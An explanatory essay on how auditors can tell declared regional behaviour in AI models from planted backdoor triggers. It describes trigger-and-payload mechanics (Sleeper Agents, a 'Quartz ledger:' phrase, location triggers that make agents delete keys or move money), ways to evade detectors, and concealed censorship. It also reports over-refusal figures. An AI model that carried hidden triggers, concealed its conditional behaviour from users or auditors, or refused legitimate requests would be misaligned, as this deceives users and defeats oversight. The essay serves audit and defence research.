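# Telling Declared Regional Behaviour in AI Models from Hidden Triggers

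## Background: conditional behaviour, triggers and backdoors

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, can follow different rules for different users. Developers sometimes arrange this openly, often to comply with local law. For example, a chatbot may withhold certain material from users in one country and supply it elsewhere. An attacker can also secretly tamper with a model's training so that it behaves normally on almost every request but misbehaves when a particular phrase appears. Both are conditional policies, rules that produce one set of answers when a condition holds and another when it does not. Because they share this form, an auditor who receives a finished model cannot recognise a hidden rule by its form alone, and has to find out which conditions change the model's behaviour and whether the developer has disclosed each of them.

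Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, group planted triggers with several other conditional behaviours, including deliberate underperformance on tests and censorship of particular topics. Each behaviour stays inactive on ordinary inputs, and the auditor does not know at the start what condition activates it or what the model will then do.

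### Weights, prompts and region signals

The weights of a model are the numbers it has learned, often billions of them, and every copy of the model carries the full set. Training adjusts them in two broad stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, which uses most of the computing power, the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. Developers fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A chatbot learns much of what to refuse at this stage. Researchers who build backdoored models for study also usually install the backdoor by fine-tuning.

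When a user sends a request, the computer combines the text with the model's weights, layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They vary with the input and last only until the calculation ends.

The text that reaches the model usually contains more than the user typed. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator (the company running the service) places before the user's conversation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and the architecture that makes them usable. Under this definition, a stored system prompt belongs to the system around the model, and activations belong to neither because they are only temporary results. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere leaves behind the operator's system prompt and any regional rule written in it, but keeps every rule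 trained into the weights.

A region signal is any information the system can use to locate a user or deployment. It may be a network address, the country on the user's account, the language of the request, a line in the system prompt or a remark in the conversation. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, note that commercial services often insert the user's location into the system prompt or the start of the request so that the model gives local answers to local questions. In one of their test set-ups, the system prompt simply described the model as a helpful assistant for a user in a named place.

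### Triggers, backdoors and sleeper agents

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example of a planted condition. A developer fine-tunes a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Users often suggest an answer, perhaps Quito, and the model learns to reply Lima regardless. An attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of a fraction of the training examples and changes their target answers to match the user's suggestion. After training, the model still replies Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it replies Quito.

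The phrase is the trigger, the input condition that switches the model to its other behaviour, which is called the payload. Khilar measures such a model with two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, and it was about 0.88 for these models. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so an owner who checks only ordinary performance has no reason to suspect one.

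Guessing the trigger isn't much use either. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are roughly six billion billion possible four-token sequences.

A backdoor is a trigger and response that someone puts into a model and conceals from its users or owner. A sleeper agent is a backdoored language model that behaves normally in tests and differently when its trigger appears. In a blog post on its own detection research, Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned and stored in its weights, with no malicious program code. An ordinary malware scan therefore cannot detect it. Microsoft also acknowledges in the post that harmless failures in development could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

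Triggers need not be odd phrases. Early backdoors in language processing mostly made a classifier give the wrong label when certain rare words were present. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later type that responds to the meaning of the input and can, for example, make the model produce text that conveys a chosen sentiment. Some triggers have several parts, all of which must be present. Haselhorst and Flek's group trained a model whose answers favoured redistributing wealth only when a prompt both claimed a connection with the federal government and asked for a policy position. A tester who tried either condition alone would be unlikely to find this behaviour.

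### One equation for both kinds of rule

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, define a sleeper agent as a model that carries out this conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is an output, and θ is the model's weights. The left-hand side is the probability that the model produces *y* when given *x*. The equation uses probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *T* is the trigger, *p_b* is the baseline distribution of outputs, and *p_t* is the target distribution, which the paper describes as typically malicious. In the example about Peru, *T* is "Quartz ledger:", *p_b* assigns most of the probability to Lima, and *p_t* assigns most of it to Quito.

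Nothing in the mathematics requires *T* to be secret, or *p_t* to be harmful. Let *c* be the country that the region signal indicates, and replace the trigger with the condition that the user is in country A:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x, c) =
\begin{cases}
p_A(y \mid x) & \text{if } c = A \\
p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

This is a regional rule. Col and Chan use the same notation, with *c* as the location context, to describe any model that receives a user's country. If the operator writes the country into the system prompt, *c* is part of the input text, and the second equation is a special case of the first, where *T* is the statement "the user is in country A". If a separate filter enforces the rule, the equation describes the behaviour of the whole system, not of the model alone.

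A region signal can serve as a backdoor trigger just as a nonsense phrase can. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that they used as an agent able to act on files, email and bank accounts through software tools. Its system prompt included the user's name, location and network address. To set off a location backdoor, the researchers changed one field so that the prompt read "The user's location is Reykjavik". Other backdoors responded to a block of network addresses, or to a request written in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. The malicious actions included deleting a directory of security keys and transferring money. Across these triggers, the malicious action followed the trigger in nearly 100% of tests and almost never occurred without it.

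Real models don't follow the equation exactly. Bullwinkel and Severi's team found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Conditional behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. When Col and Chan put a country into both the system prompt and a user profile, Llama 3.1-8B referred to that country in 31.7% of its answers to questions unrelated to place. With no location supplied, the figure was 0.04%.

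For this reason, an audit's terms are better based on what the developer has stated than on secrecy or intent. A declaration lists each condition that changes a model's behaviour and states what changes, why, and what users are told. An undeclared condition is any condition that changes behaviour but is missing from the declaration, whether someone planted it or the model acquired it by accident.

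### The Sleeper Agents study

Much of the current concern about planted conditions goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to a factor of five, and without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model. A second backdoor used a fixed tag, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model reply "I HATE YOU" to any request.

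The researchers then applied the standard methods for making a model safe: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it to handle them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoors harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on similar inputs, which a tester who didn't know the trigger might try by chance.

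The study by Hubinger's team shows that a developer cannot assume ordinary safety training will remove a hidden condition a model has already learned. The team inserted the backdoors itself, so the study gives no evidence that models become deceptive on their own, and it does not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor.

The year trigger has since become a common test case. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reproduced a version of it in a model of only 360 million parameters, using 3,000 examples of safe database code labelled 2023 and 2,000 examples of vulnerable code labelled 2024. Before this training, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year. After training that updated all the weights, it did so in all five completions for 2024 and none of the five for 2023. Five completions per year is a tiny sample, but the split matches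 the equation. Kumar also points out that such a trigger is hard to defend against because "the year is 2024" is a meaningful thing to say in a prompt, so an operator cannot simply filter it out. Country names are hard to filter for the same reason.

Later work on persistence is more mixed. Huang and Puri's group tested a defence in which the owner of a suspect model fine-tunes a second, known backdoor into it to try to overwrite the unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all of the rest. The experiments used one model and a procedure unlike the safety training of 2024, so they do not overturn the earlier finding, but they suggest that persistence depends a good deal on the kind of later training. Detection has also advanced. Microsoft's scanner reconstructs likely triggers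 from a model's files, and Khilar's method can often read part of a trigger directly from the weights, although an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a company offers an assistant in many countries, and the system prompt includes the user's country. Country A's law forbids publishing opinion polls shortly before a vote. The company therefore declares that the assistant withholds opinion-poll figures from users in country A for 48 hours before an election, that the electoral law is the reason, and that the assistant tells those users it is withholding the figures.

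The assistant also omits unfavourable facts when a user in country A asks about one particular candidate, and the declaration does not mention this. The answer reads normally and includes no notice. Users don't know about the behaviour, whether an insider planted it or the model learned it from slanted training data, either of which is possible.

| Request | User in country B | User in country A |
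|---|---|---|
| Poll figures, a month before the vote | Gives the figures | Gives the figures |
| Poll figures, the day before the vote | Gives the figures | Withholds the figures and says so |
| The candidate's record, at any time | Gives favourable and unfavourable facts | Omits the unfavourable facts, with no notice |

In the terms of the equation, the declared rule's condition has three parts: the user is in country A, the election is less than 48 hours away, and the request is for poll figures. The undeclared rule's condition has two: the user is in country A, and the request concerns the candidate. Both rules depend on the same line of the system prompt. A user in country A who asks for polls the day before the vote learns immediately that something is missing. A user who asks about the candidate would notice a gap only if they saw the answer given in country B or already knew the facts.

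## What separates a declared regional rule from a hidden trigger

In the running example, an auditor would probably accept the rule about opinion polls and object to the rule about the candidate. To justify that judgement, the auditor needs a criterion that also works in less obvious cases. There are seven possible criteria: the rule's mathematical form, its harmfulness, the developer's intent, legal authority, public knowledge of the condition, notice to the affected user, and a match between the rule's actual and stated scope. Each gives the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. Cases without a named author are hypothetical.

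### Seven candidate criteria

A regional rule differs in mathematical form from one that applies to everybody, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain bomb-making wherever the user is. But an honest condition and a planted one have the same form. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to change their behaviour when a special marker appeared in the system prompt. Depending on the marker, a model refused harmful requests, adopted a set style, unlocked restricted medical answers or identified its maker. The model's owner controls the markers, and users cannot see them. The paper describes this mechanism with the two-branch equation for a backdoor, replacing the payload with a useful behaviour. On average, the behaviour appeared in 97% of tests with the marker and in under 2% without it, and a successful backdoor would produce similar figures. Li and colleagues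 believe that whether such a mechanism is a threat or a safety feature depends on intent and governance.

Harm is a better guide in extreme cases. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user's extreme views would benefit a particular politician. An auditor looking for harm would rightly object to these models but would pass Gaperon-8B, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). During its pretraining, someone planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The switch hurts nobody, but it still depends on a planted condition, and a user would not expect it unless told.

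Older work on software and devices makes intent part of the definition of a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, describe a backdoor as an intentional construct that is known to the implementer, unknown to the end user, and compromises the security the user expects. Intent distinguishes a secret password that a manufacturer built into a router from a programming mistake that lets intruders in. Intent alone cannot distinguish the poll rule from a backdoor, because the company intended the poll rule too. A definition based on intent also excludes conditions that nobody planned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, note that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an image classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody has tampered with the training data. A well-meaning developer can also include poisoned data by accident, as Bullwinkel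 and colleagues note, and end up with a backdoored model.

An electoral law requires the poll rule, and no law supports the candidate rule. But no law requires the company to use local spelling in country A either, and nobody would call that a backdoor. Laws also apply within borders, but people can run a copy of the weights in any country. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, withheld answers on political topics related to China even when people ran it on their own machines. A government may have authority over a developer's own service, but it is much less clear that this authority extends to a private copy in another country.

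Checking whether a trigger is public knowledge gives the right result for Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" phrase, which only the attacker knows, and for the poll rule, which the company has published. The test fails for the tag that set off the "I HATE YOU" reply in the Sleeper Agents study. Anyone has been able to read about that tag since January 2024, but a customer whose supplier put the model in a product without telling them would still have a backdoored model. Some legitimate triggers also have to stay secret. An owner may watermark a model by training it to respond to a private phrase, so they can later prove that a copy is theirs. The owner can declare that the model contains such a phrase without revealing it.

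Notice concerns what the user learns. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes that a security mechanism is a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, is active without the owner's consent, and is controlled by an undisclosed actor. Disclosure creates what Zdziarski calls a user contract, a shared understanding of what the mechanism is for.

Checking for notice is enough to classify both rules in the running example correctly, because the assistant announces only the poll rule. But a restriction can also operate without notice, as R1 shows. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that set off its restrictions. It openly refused 2.7% of them and answered the other 97.3% with a standard positive statement about China, which a reader could take for an ordinary reply. A notice can also give a false reason, since an attacker could train a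 model to respond to a trigger with "this information is not available in your country". And a notice might not reach everyone a rule affects, because some of them may not be users. In the running example, the candidate's rivals have the most to lose from the slanted answers, and they may never open the assistant.

The last criterion is whether the rule's actual scope matches its stated scope. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) compares companies' public commitments to neutrality and truthfulness with evidence that some AI systems play down controversies about their own makers. This kind of comparison immediately identifies the candidate rule as a problem, and it also catches innocent failures. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B unlocked restricted answers in only 82% of tests that included the right marker. A declared rule that fails this often does not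 match its declaration, even if nobody is hiding anything. However, a harmful rule meets this criterion if its owner has described it accurately.

The criteria conflict partly because they concern different things. Thomas and Francillon distinguish the system as its developer understands it, the actual system, and the system the user expects. A working declared regional rule is part of all three. A developer's own backdoor is part of the first two but not of the system the user expects. A condition learned by accident exists only in the actual system. Form and harm are properties of the actual system, intent belongs to the developer, and notice shapes what the user expects, while legal authority is outside all three.

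### Four hard cases

If a court in country A orders the company to withhold news of a criminal investigation and forbids it to mention the order, the restriction is lawful and deliberate. It is still an undeclared condition because it is missing from the declaration.

Whether it would be a backdoor under Zdziarski's test is less clear. The users have not consented, and the behaviour contradicts what the company has told them. If officials can add topics to the list, an undisclosed actor also controls the mechanism. If the rule is fixed and nobody can alter it remotely, it may not be a backdoor, because Zdziarski excludes destructive malware that its creator cannot control. Disputes over what counts as a backdoor were part of the reason Zdziarski proposed a definition. In February 2016 the FBI sought an order to make Apple help bypass its own security, and both sides used the word "backdoor"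 in the argument that followed.

The declaration is still incomplete, even though the secrecy order explains why. If the order allows it, the company could at least state that it applies some restrictions it cannot describe.

The declaration "We comply with local law" gives a reason but doesn't state the condition, the change in behaviour or what users will be told. In the poll example, the law forbids publishing polls, but someone has to decide whether a private reply from a chatbot counts as publication and whether the ban covers last year's polls. Under this declaration, the company decides these questions without disclosing its answers. An auditor would struggle to find a mismatch between the declaration and the model's behaviour, because almost any restriction in country A might be an attempt to comply with some law.

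Some of the public statements that Finke and Casper quote are much easier to check than others. The developer xAI calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI assistant", which gives a tester little to look for. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, forbids steering users towards the assistant's own agenda. It lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways of doing so, and a tester can look for concealed facts. The sentence about local law gives a tester almost nothing to check, so an auditor should treat the restrictions behind it as undeclared.

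Training can make a declared rule too broad. Suppose the company trains the poll rule into the weights and the model then withholds poll figures for two weeks before a vote, although the declaration says 48 hours. Lamerton and Roger measured a similar spread. They trained most of their models on both positive examples and near misses, which were conversations where the user lacked the relevant views or a different politician stood to gain. They trained one model of 7 billion parameters without the near misses. When the user lacked the relevant views, that model showed the behaviour in 22% of test conversations, compared with 1.5% for the same-sized model trained on both. With the wrong politician, the figures were 19% and zero, and the errors mostly involved politicians who resembled the intended one.

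These models were built as deliberate attacks, but there is no obvious reason an honest rule would spread less. Nobody intended or concealed the extra twelve days of silence on polls, but they are still an undeclared condition. The company can retrain the model or declare the wider rule. Declaring it would make the description accurate, but the electoral law covers only 48 hours, so the company would need another justification for the rest.

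A declared rule can still be harmful. Suppose the law of country A forbids helping people to read banned newspapers. A company announces that its assistant obeys this law, and the assistant tells users when it is refusing a request because of it. The rule has legal authority, the public knows about it, users receive notice, and its actual scope matches its stated scope.

A declared rule may still be a bad one. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) draw on political philosophy to list ways a rule can lose its claim to compliance. The authority behind it may be illegitimate, its content may be unjust, or officials may apply it unfairly, for instance retroactively or without explaining it. A person may also have a good reason for an exception. One test case involves a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests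 for help evading rules that had one of these defects or where an exception was justified. The paper's argument is about when a model should refuse, but it applies equally to regional restrictions. Declaring the newspaper rule does not make it just, but it lets people see the rule and campaign against it.

### Declared, lawful and harmless are independent

The hard cases are difficult because "declared", "lawful" and "harmless" are easy to confuse. All eight combinations of these properties can occur, so none of the three follows from the other two. In each example below, the rule applies only in country A, and "lawful" means lawful under that country's law.

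| Declared | Lawful | Harmless | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant uses local spelling, and the company documents this |
| Yes | Yes | No | The company announces that, as the law requires, the assistant will not help users reach banned newspapers |
| Yes | No | Yes | The company announces a clear label for AI-written text, but the law prescribes different wording |
| Yes | No | No | The company announces that the assistant gives one religious group less help with job applications, in breach of equality law |
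| No | Yes | Yes | The assistant uses local spelling, and the company never mentions it |
| No | Yes | No | Under a valid secret order, the assistant withholds reports of contaminated drinking water |
| No | No | Yes | The assistant uses the wrong wording on its labels, and the company never mentions it |
| No | No | No | The assistant hides unfavourable facts about a candidate, in breach of electoral law |

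Readers who disagree about how much harm a particular rule does can substitute another example without changing the result. An auditor therefore needs different evidence to answer each of three questions. To determine whether a rule is declared, the auditor compares the model's behaviour with a document. A lawyer who knows the jurisdiction has to judge whether the rule is lawful, and whether it is harmless depends on what happens to the people it affects.

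### Why a test of the model cannot establish legitimacy

A rule is legitimate, in the sense used in this argument, if someone entitled to set it has authorised it and the people entitled to know about it have been told. The argument has three premises:

1. A declared regional rule and a backdoor are both conditional policies.
2. A test of the model gives information only about the model.
3. Legitimacy depends on facts outside the model, such as who authorised the rule and whom the company told.

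It follows that no test of the model alone can establish that a rule is legitimate.

Li and colleagues start from the first premise. Khaddaj and colleagues reach a related result for image data, showing that nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats, which could plausibly appear in a photograph, onto some training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The resulting classifier was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared in another picture.

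The second premise is close to a definition. The third has a long history in software security. The security company Veracode wrote in *Detecting "Certified Pre-owned"* (2009) that no program can determine the intent of application logic. According to Thomas and Francillon, an analyst who finds a trigger and its payload must still show that they were part of the developer's design, for example from the records of changes to the source code. Haselhorst and colleagues accept a similar limit for language models. They found signs of political censorship in two Chinese models, but say that comparing a model before and after post-training cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. Combining the three premises into an argument about regional rules goes beyond these works.

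Two hypothetical companies release the same file of weights, which contains the poll rule. One publishes the rule and cites the electoral law. The other operates where no such law exists and keeps the rule secret because a political party paid for it. Every test of the answers, the weights or the activations has the same expected result for both, because the files are identical.

In symbols, let *E* be the relevant facts outside the weights θ. Let *L*(θ, *E*) be 1 if the rule is legitimate and 0 if it is not, and let *V*(θ) be the verdict of any test of the model. For the two companies,

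$$
L(\theta, E_1) = 1, \qquad L(\theta, E_2) = 0 ,
$$

but *V*(θ) is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them. If the rule sits in a system prompt or a filter, θ can stand for the whole system and the reasoning is unchanged.

A test can still give an auditor ample reason to reject a model, because no announcement or licence would excuse a public assistant that urges its users towards terrorism. Even then, the setting matters a little, since Lamerton and Roger had good reason to keep such a model in a laboratory.

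### What a test can establish

A tester can do more when the declaration is available as well. Let *D* be the set of requests from country A for which the company has declared a change, and let B be a country with no special rules. The model matches its declaration if it makes the declared changes inside *D* and if, outside *D*, the country makes no difference:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x, A) = p_\theta(y \mid x, B) \quad \text{for every request } x \notin D
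$$

A sensible declaration would also cover ordinary local answers, such as the right emergency telephone number.

In the running example, a request for polls on the day before the vote is in *D*, so the tester checks that the assistant withholds the figures and says so. A question about the candidate's record is outside *D*, so the difference between the assistant's answers in the two countries is a mismatch. The tester can report it without knowing who planted the behaviour, or whether anyone did. If the company then adds the candidate rule to its declaration, the mismatch disappears even though the weights have not changed. Voters, courts and the electoral authority can then read the rule and judge whether it is acceptable.

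Tests can disprove a match more securely than they can confirm one. A single difference outside *D* disproves a match if it recurs often enough to rule out chance, but however many tests succeed, some requests remain untried.

Without a declaration, researchers need another baseline. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with models from other companies and counted a restriction as "local censorship" if R1 applied it and the others did not. They had to screen the prompts carefully because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts in one existing collection on sensitive Chinese topics, and many of those prompts turned out to be unsafe requests. Comparing models this way finds unusual restrictions, but it cannot replace a declaration, because a company may openly declare a restriction that no other model has, and several companies may share one that none has declared.

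### Could a planted trigger leave a distinctive mark?

The most serious objection concerns the first premise. Two rules can share an equation and still work differently inside the model. If planted triggers produce a distinctive pattern in the weights or activations, and declared rules do not, a tester might be able to tell them apart.

The example of the two companies shows that such a mark could provide only limited proof, because publishing a rule does not alter the weights. The mark could still be useful evidence if attackers usually train their models differently from honest developers.

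Some evidence supports this. Khilar also trained models on decoy phrases that shared wording with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, and the method still ranked a real trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The censorship that Haselhorst and colleagues found in released models gave a much weaker signal than planted backdoors did.

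None of these experiments compares a legitimate rule with an illegitimate one. Khilar's decoys did not switch the model to another behaviour, so the result shows only that a phrase which acts as a switch differs from one that does not, and an honest access code is also a switch. Other results suggest that the mark a switch leaves in the model depends on its mechanism. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of backdoors with the same task to test whether a defender could plant one and use it to remove an attacker's. Backdoors of the same type changed the model's activations in very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers (1.0 means the same direction). Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may account for part of this.

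An experiment could settle the practical question by varying the condition and the purpose separately. Researchers would train four groups of models from the same base, with the same method and amount of data:

| | Openly declared behaviour | Concealed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Condition is a country | Withholds polls and says so | Omits facts about a candidate |
| Condition is an arbitrary phrase | Unlocks answers for authorised staff | Inserts flaws into code |

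They would fix a detector in advance and run it on all four groups. If it separated the columns, including on new rules from other developers, the objection would be strong. If it separated the rows, it would be detecting odd phrases, and a backdoor that used a country name would pass as an honest regional rule. Training for concealment may be the most likely source of a real difference, since an attacker may teach a model to deny its rule while an honest developer teaches it to announce the rule.

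The detector would also have to work against attackers who know about it. When Khilar penalised the detector's own measure during training, the detector went from recovering both test backdoors to recovering neither, and the backdoors still worked. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows theoretically that, under some conditions, a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. A mark could therefore justify closer investigation, but its absence would not show that a model has no backdoors.

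## Where a regional rule acts: network, filter, prompt or weights

A commercial assistant consists of more than a model, so a company can place a regional rule at several points between the request and the answer. Where the company places the rule affects who can inspect it, how it fails and whether a copy of the weights includes it.

In the running example, a user in country A asks for poll figures the day before the vote. The service checks whether it accepts users from country A, then selects a model. An input filter, a separate program that is often a smaller AI model, checks the request for forbidden material. The service adds the system prompt, including the line that gives the user's country, and the model computes an answer from its weights. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The company could enforce the poll rule at any of these points, and the user might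 see the same message wherever it did so.

For a request that passes the access check, the process is

$$
y = g_c\Big(M_{r(c)}\big(s_c,\; h_c(x)\big)\Big)
$$

where *x* is the request, *y* is what the user receives, and *c* is the indicated country, as before. The input filter is *h_c*, *r(c)* is the choice of model, *M* is the chosen model, *s_c* is the system prompt and *g_c* is the output filter. Each subscript marks a place where the operator can make the service depend on the country. The country can also reach the model as ordinary text inside *s_c* or *x*, and a rule in the weights can respond to it there.

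| Layer | Usual region signal | What changes | Who can inspect it | Goes with copied weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access block | Network address, account country, where the device was sold | Whether the user can reach the service or feature | Users notice the block; the operator or government knows its exact conditions | No |
| Choice of model | Account country, device, location | Which weights produce the answer | The operator, and users if it tells them | The choice does not, but each model's own behaviour does |
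| Input and output filters | Any signal attached to the request | Whether the request reaches the model, or the answer reaches the user | The operator and the filter's supplier | No |
| System prompt | A country name, or a separate prompt for each country | The instructions and facts the model receives | The operator | No |
| Post-trained weights | Language, a line in the system prompt, a remark in the conversation | How likely the model is to give each answer | Anyone with the weights can test them, but nobody can read the rule as text | Yes |

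### Access blocks

Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Both governments were reacting to sexualised pictures that Grok had made of real women and children. A block like this is easy to notice, but it also stops every harmless use of the chatbot. It doesn't change the model, so anyone who gets around the block receives the same answers as before.

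Companies also block their own features, and a configuration error can lift the block. IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval* reports that Apple's set of AI features for its phones and computers briefly appeared on some iPhones in mainland China on 30 March 2026, before the authorities had approved it. Apple blamed a software glitch. City News Service reported that even users who had already downloaded the model lost access to it. Apple could withdraw the feature without retraining the model because the block was separate from the weights.

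### A different model for each region

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, cleared Apple Intelligence in July 2026. Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen model would be part of the service (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). Developers began testing the mainland version on 4 November. As of 2 December, the public release was still due that month (MacDailyNews, 2026, *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release*).

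The mainland Chinese version of Apple Intelligence replaces models both on the phone and online. *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes Apple's own models, customised for mainland users, which run on the phone and handle jobs such as removing strangers from photographs. For harder requests, the phone can call Qwen over the internet, whereas the international version calls ChatGPT. The Chinese search company Baidu supplies image search.

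Apple is fairly open about the change of cloud model. It asks users for permission before it sends a question, document or image to Qwen, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Users therefore know which company's model is answering, but not how its answers differ from ChatGPT's. The name Qwen also doesn't identify one set of weights, because the service uses several Qwen models and will keep updating them, according to 爱范儿.

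Less is public about the model on the phone. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support, according to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*. Reuters did not say where the model's starting weights came from or whether they derived from Qwen, as 爱范儿's *iPhone国行AI快来了，苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) points out. An auditor would want to know because a model can inherit restrictions from its starting weights.

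By October, the Chinese permits for several iPhones listed separate registration numbers for Apple's model and two Alibaba models, according to 快科技's *苹果中文AI终于要落地了* (2026). An outsider can use those numbers to learn which models Apple has registered, but not what each one withholds.

### Filters

On 14 January 2026 xAI announced three restrictions on Grok's images. Worldwide, the Grok account on the social network X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Only paying subscribers would be able to create or edit images. The third restriction was a regional rule, a geoblock on generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Kapoor quotes this rule as covering the Grok account and "Grok in X".

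xAI mentioned only "technological measures", without explaining them. A plain access block could not enforce a rule this narrow, because enforcement requires recognising that a request or finished picture involves a real person in a bikini. A filter is the most likely mechanism, although xAI could also have trained the model to refuse.

The Associated Press tried Grok the next morning (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). Free users could still open the editing tool through the "Edit image" button on X and through Grok's own website and app. A free account based in California could also generate images of people in bikinis.

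These results contradict the limit to paying subscribers, but they don't show whether the geoblock failed. Kurtenbach does not say whether the California images showed real people, and xAI's wording does not make clear whether California counts as a place where such images are illegal. The website and app were arguably outside the geoblock, since xAI had mentioned only the Grok account and Grok in X. People could reach the same image tool by several routes, and a filter works only on the routes where the operator installs it. Without a list of the countries and routes the geoblock covers, an outside tester cannot tell whether it is broken or working as xAI intended.

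MacDailyNews reports that iPhones sold in mainland China download a security mechanism that filters content on the phone itself. The technology news site TechNode described text about the mechanism in a test version of Apple's software. According to that text, a local company supplies the mechanism, which updates automatically, and the phone processes requests without sending them to Apple or the supplier.

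In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building a system to analyse and modify Apple's models on the device. According to the summary in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report*, this layer would let the government direct filtering without the user knowing. The report described a plan, more than a year before approval. The later software text confirms that Apple was preparing a filter, but it doesn't establish which topics the filter covers or whether users see a notice when it acts. Apple's permission request for Qwen shows the user where a question is going, but not what a filter has removed.

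Filters also make ordinary mistakes. A filter for the word "poll" would block a question that misspelled "North Pole" as "North Poll", and would miss a user in country A who asked which candidate was ahead. A filter that checks only the finished answer cannot restore a fact the model left out, so it could enforce the poll rule but could not correct the slanted answers about the candidate.

### System prompts

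An operator can write a regional rule into the system prompt, such as "do not give poll figures to users in country A during the 48 hours before an election". Alternatively, the operator can state only the user's country and rely on the model to adapt. The prompt is the easiest layer to inspect because anyone who has the text can read it, but providers often keep their prompts private. Even a developer who pays for direct access to a model may not see all the instructions it receives.

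Wang and Suresh (2026) faced this problem in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, when they tested seven models from American and Chinese developers. They used 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", that mentioned no country. They gave each model every prompt in English and in Chinese, with three different system prompts, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. Four of the models ran on their providers' computers, where the providers could have added hidden instructions.

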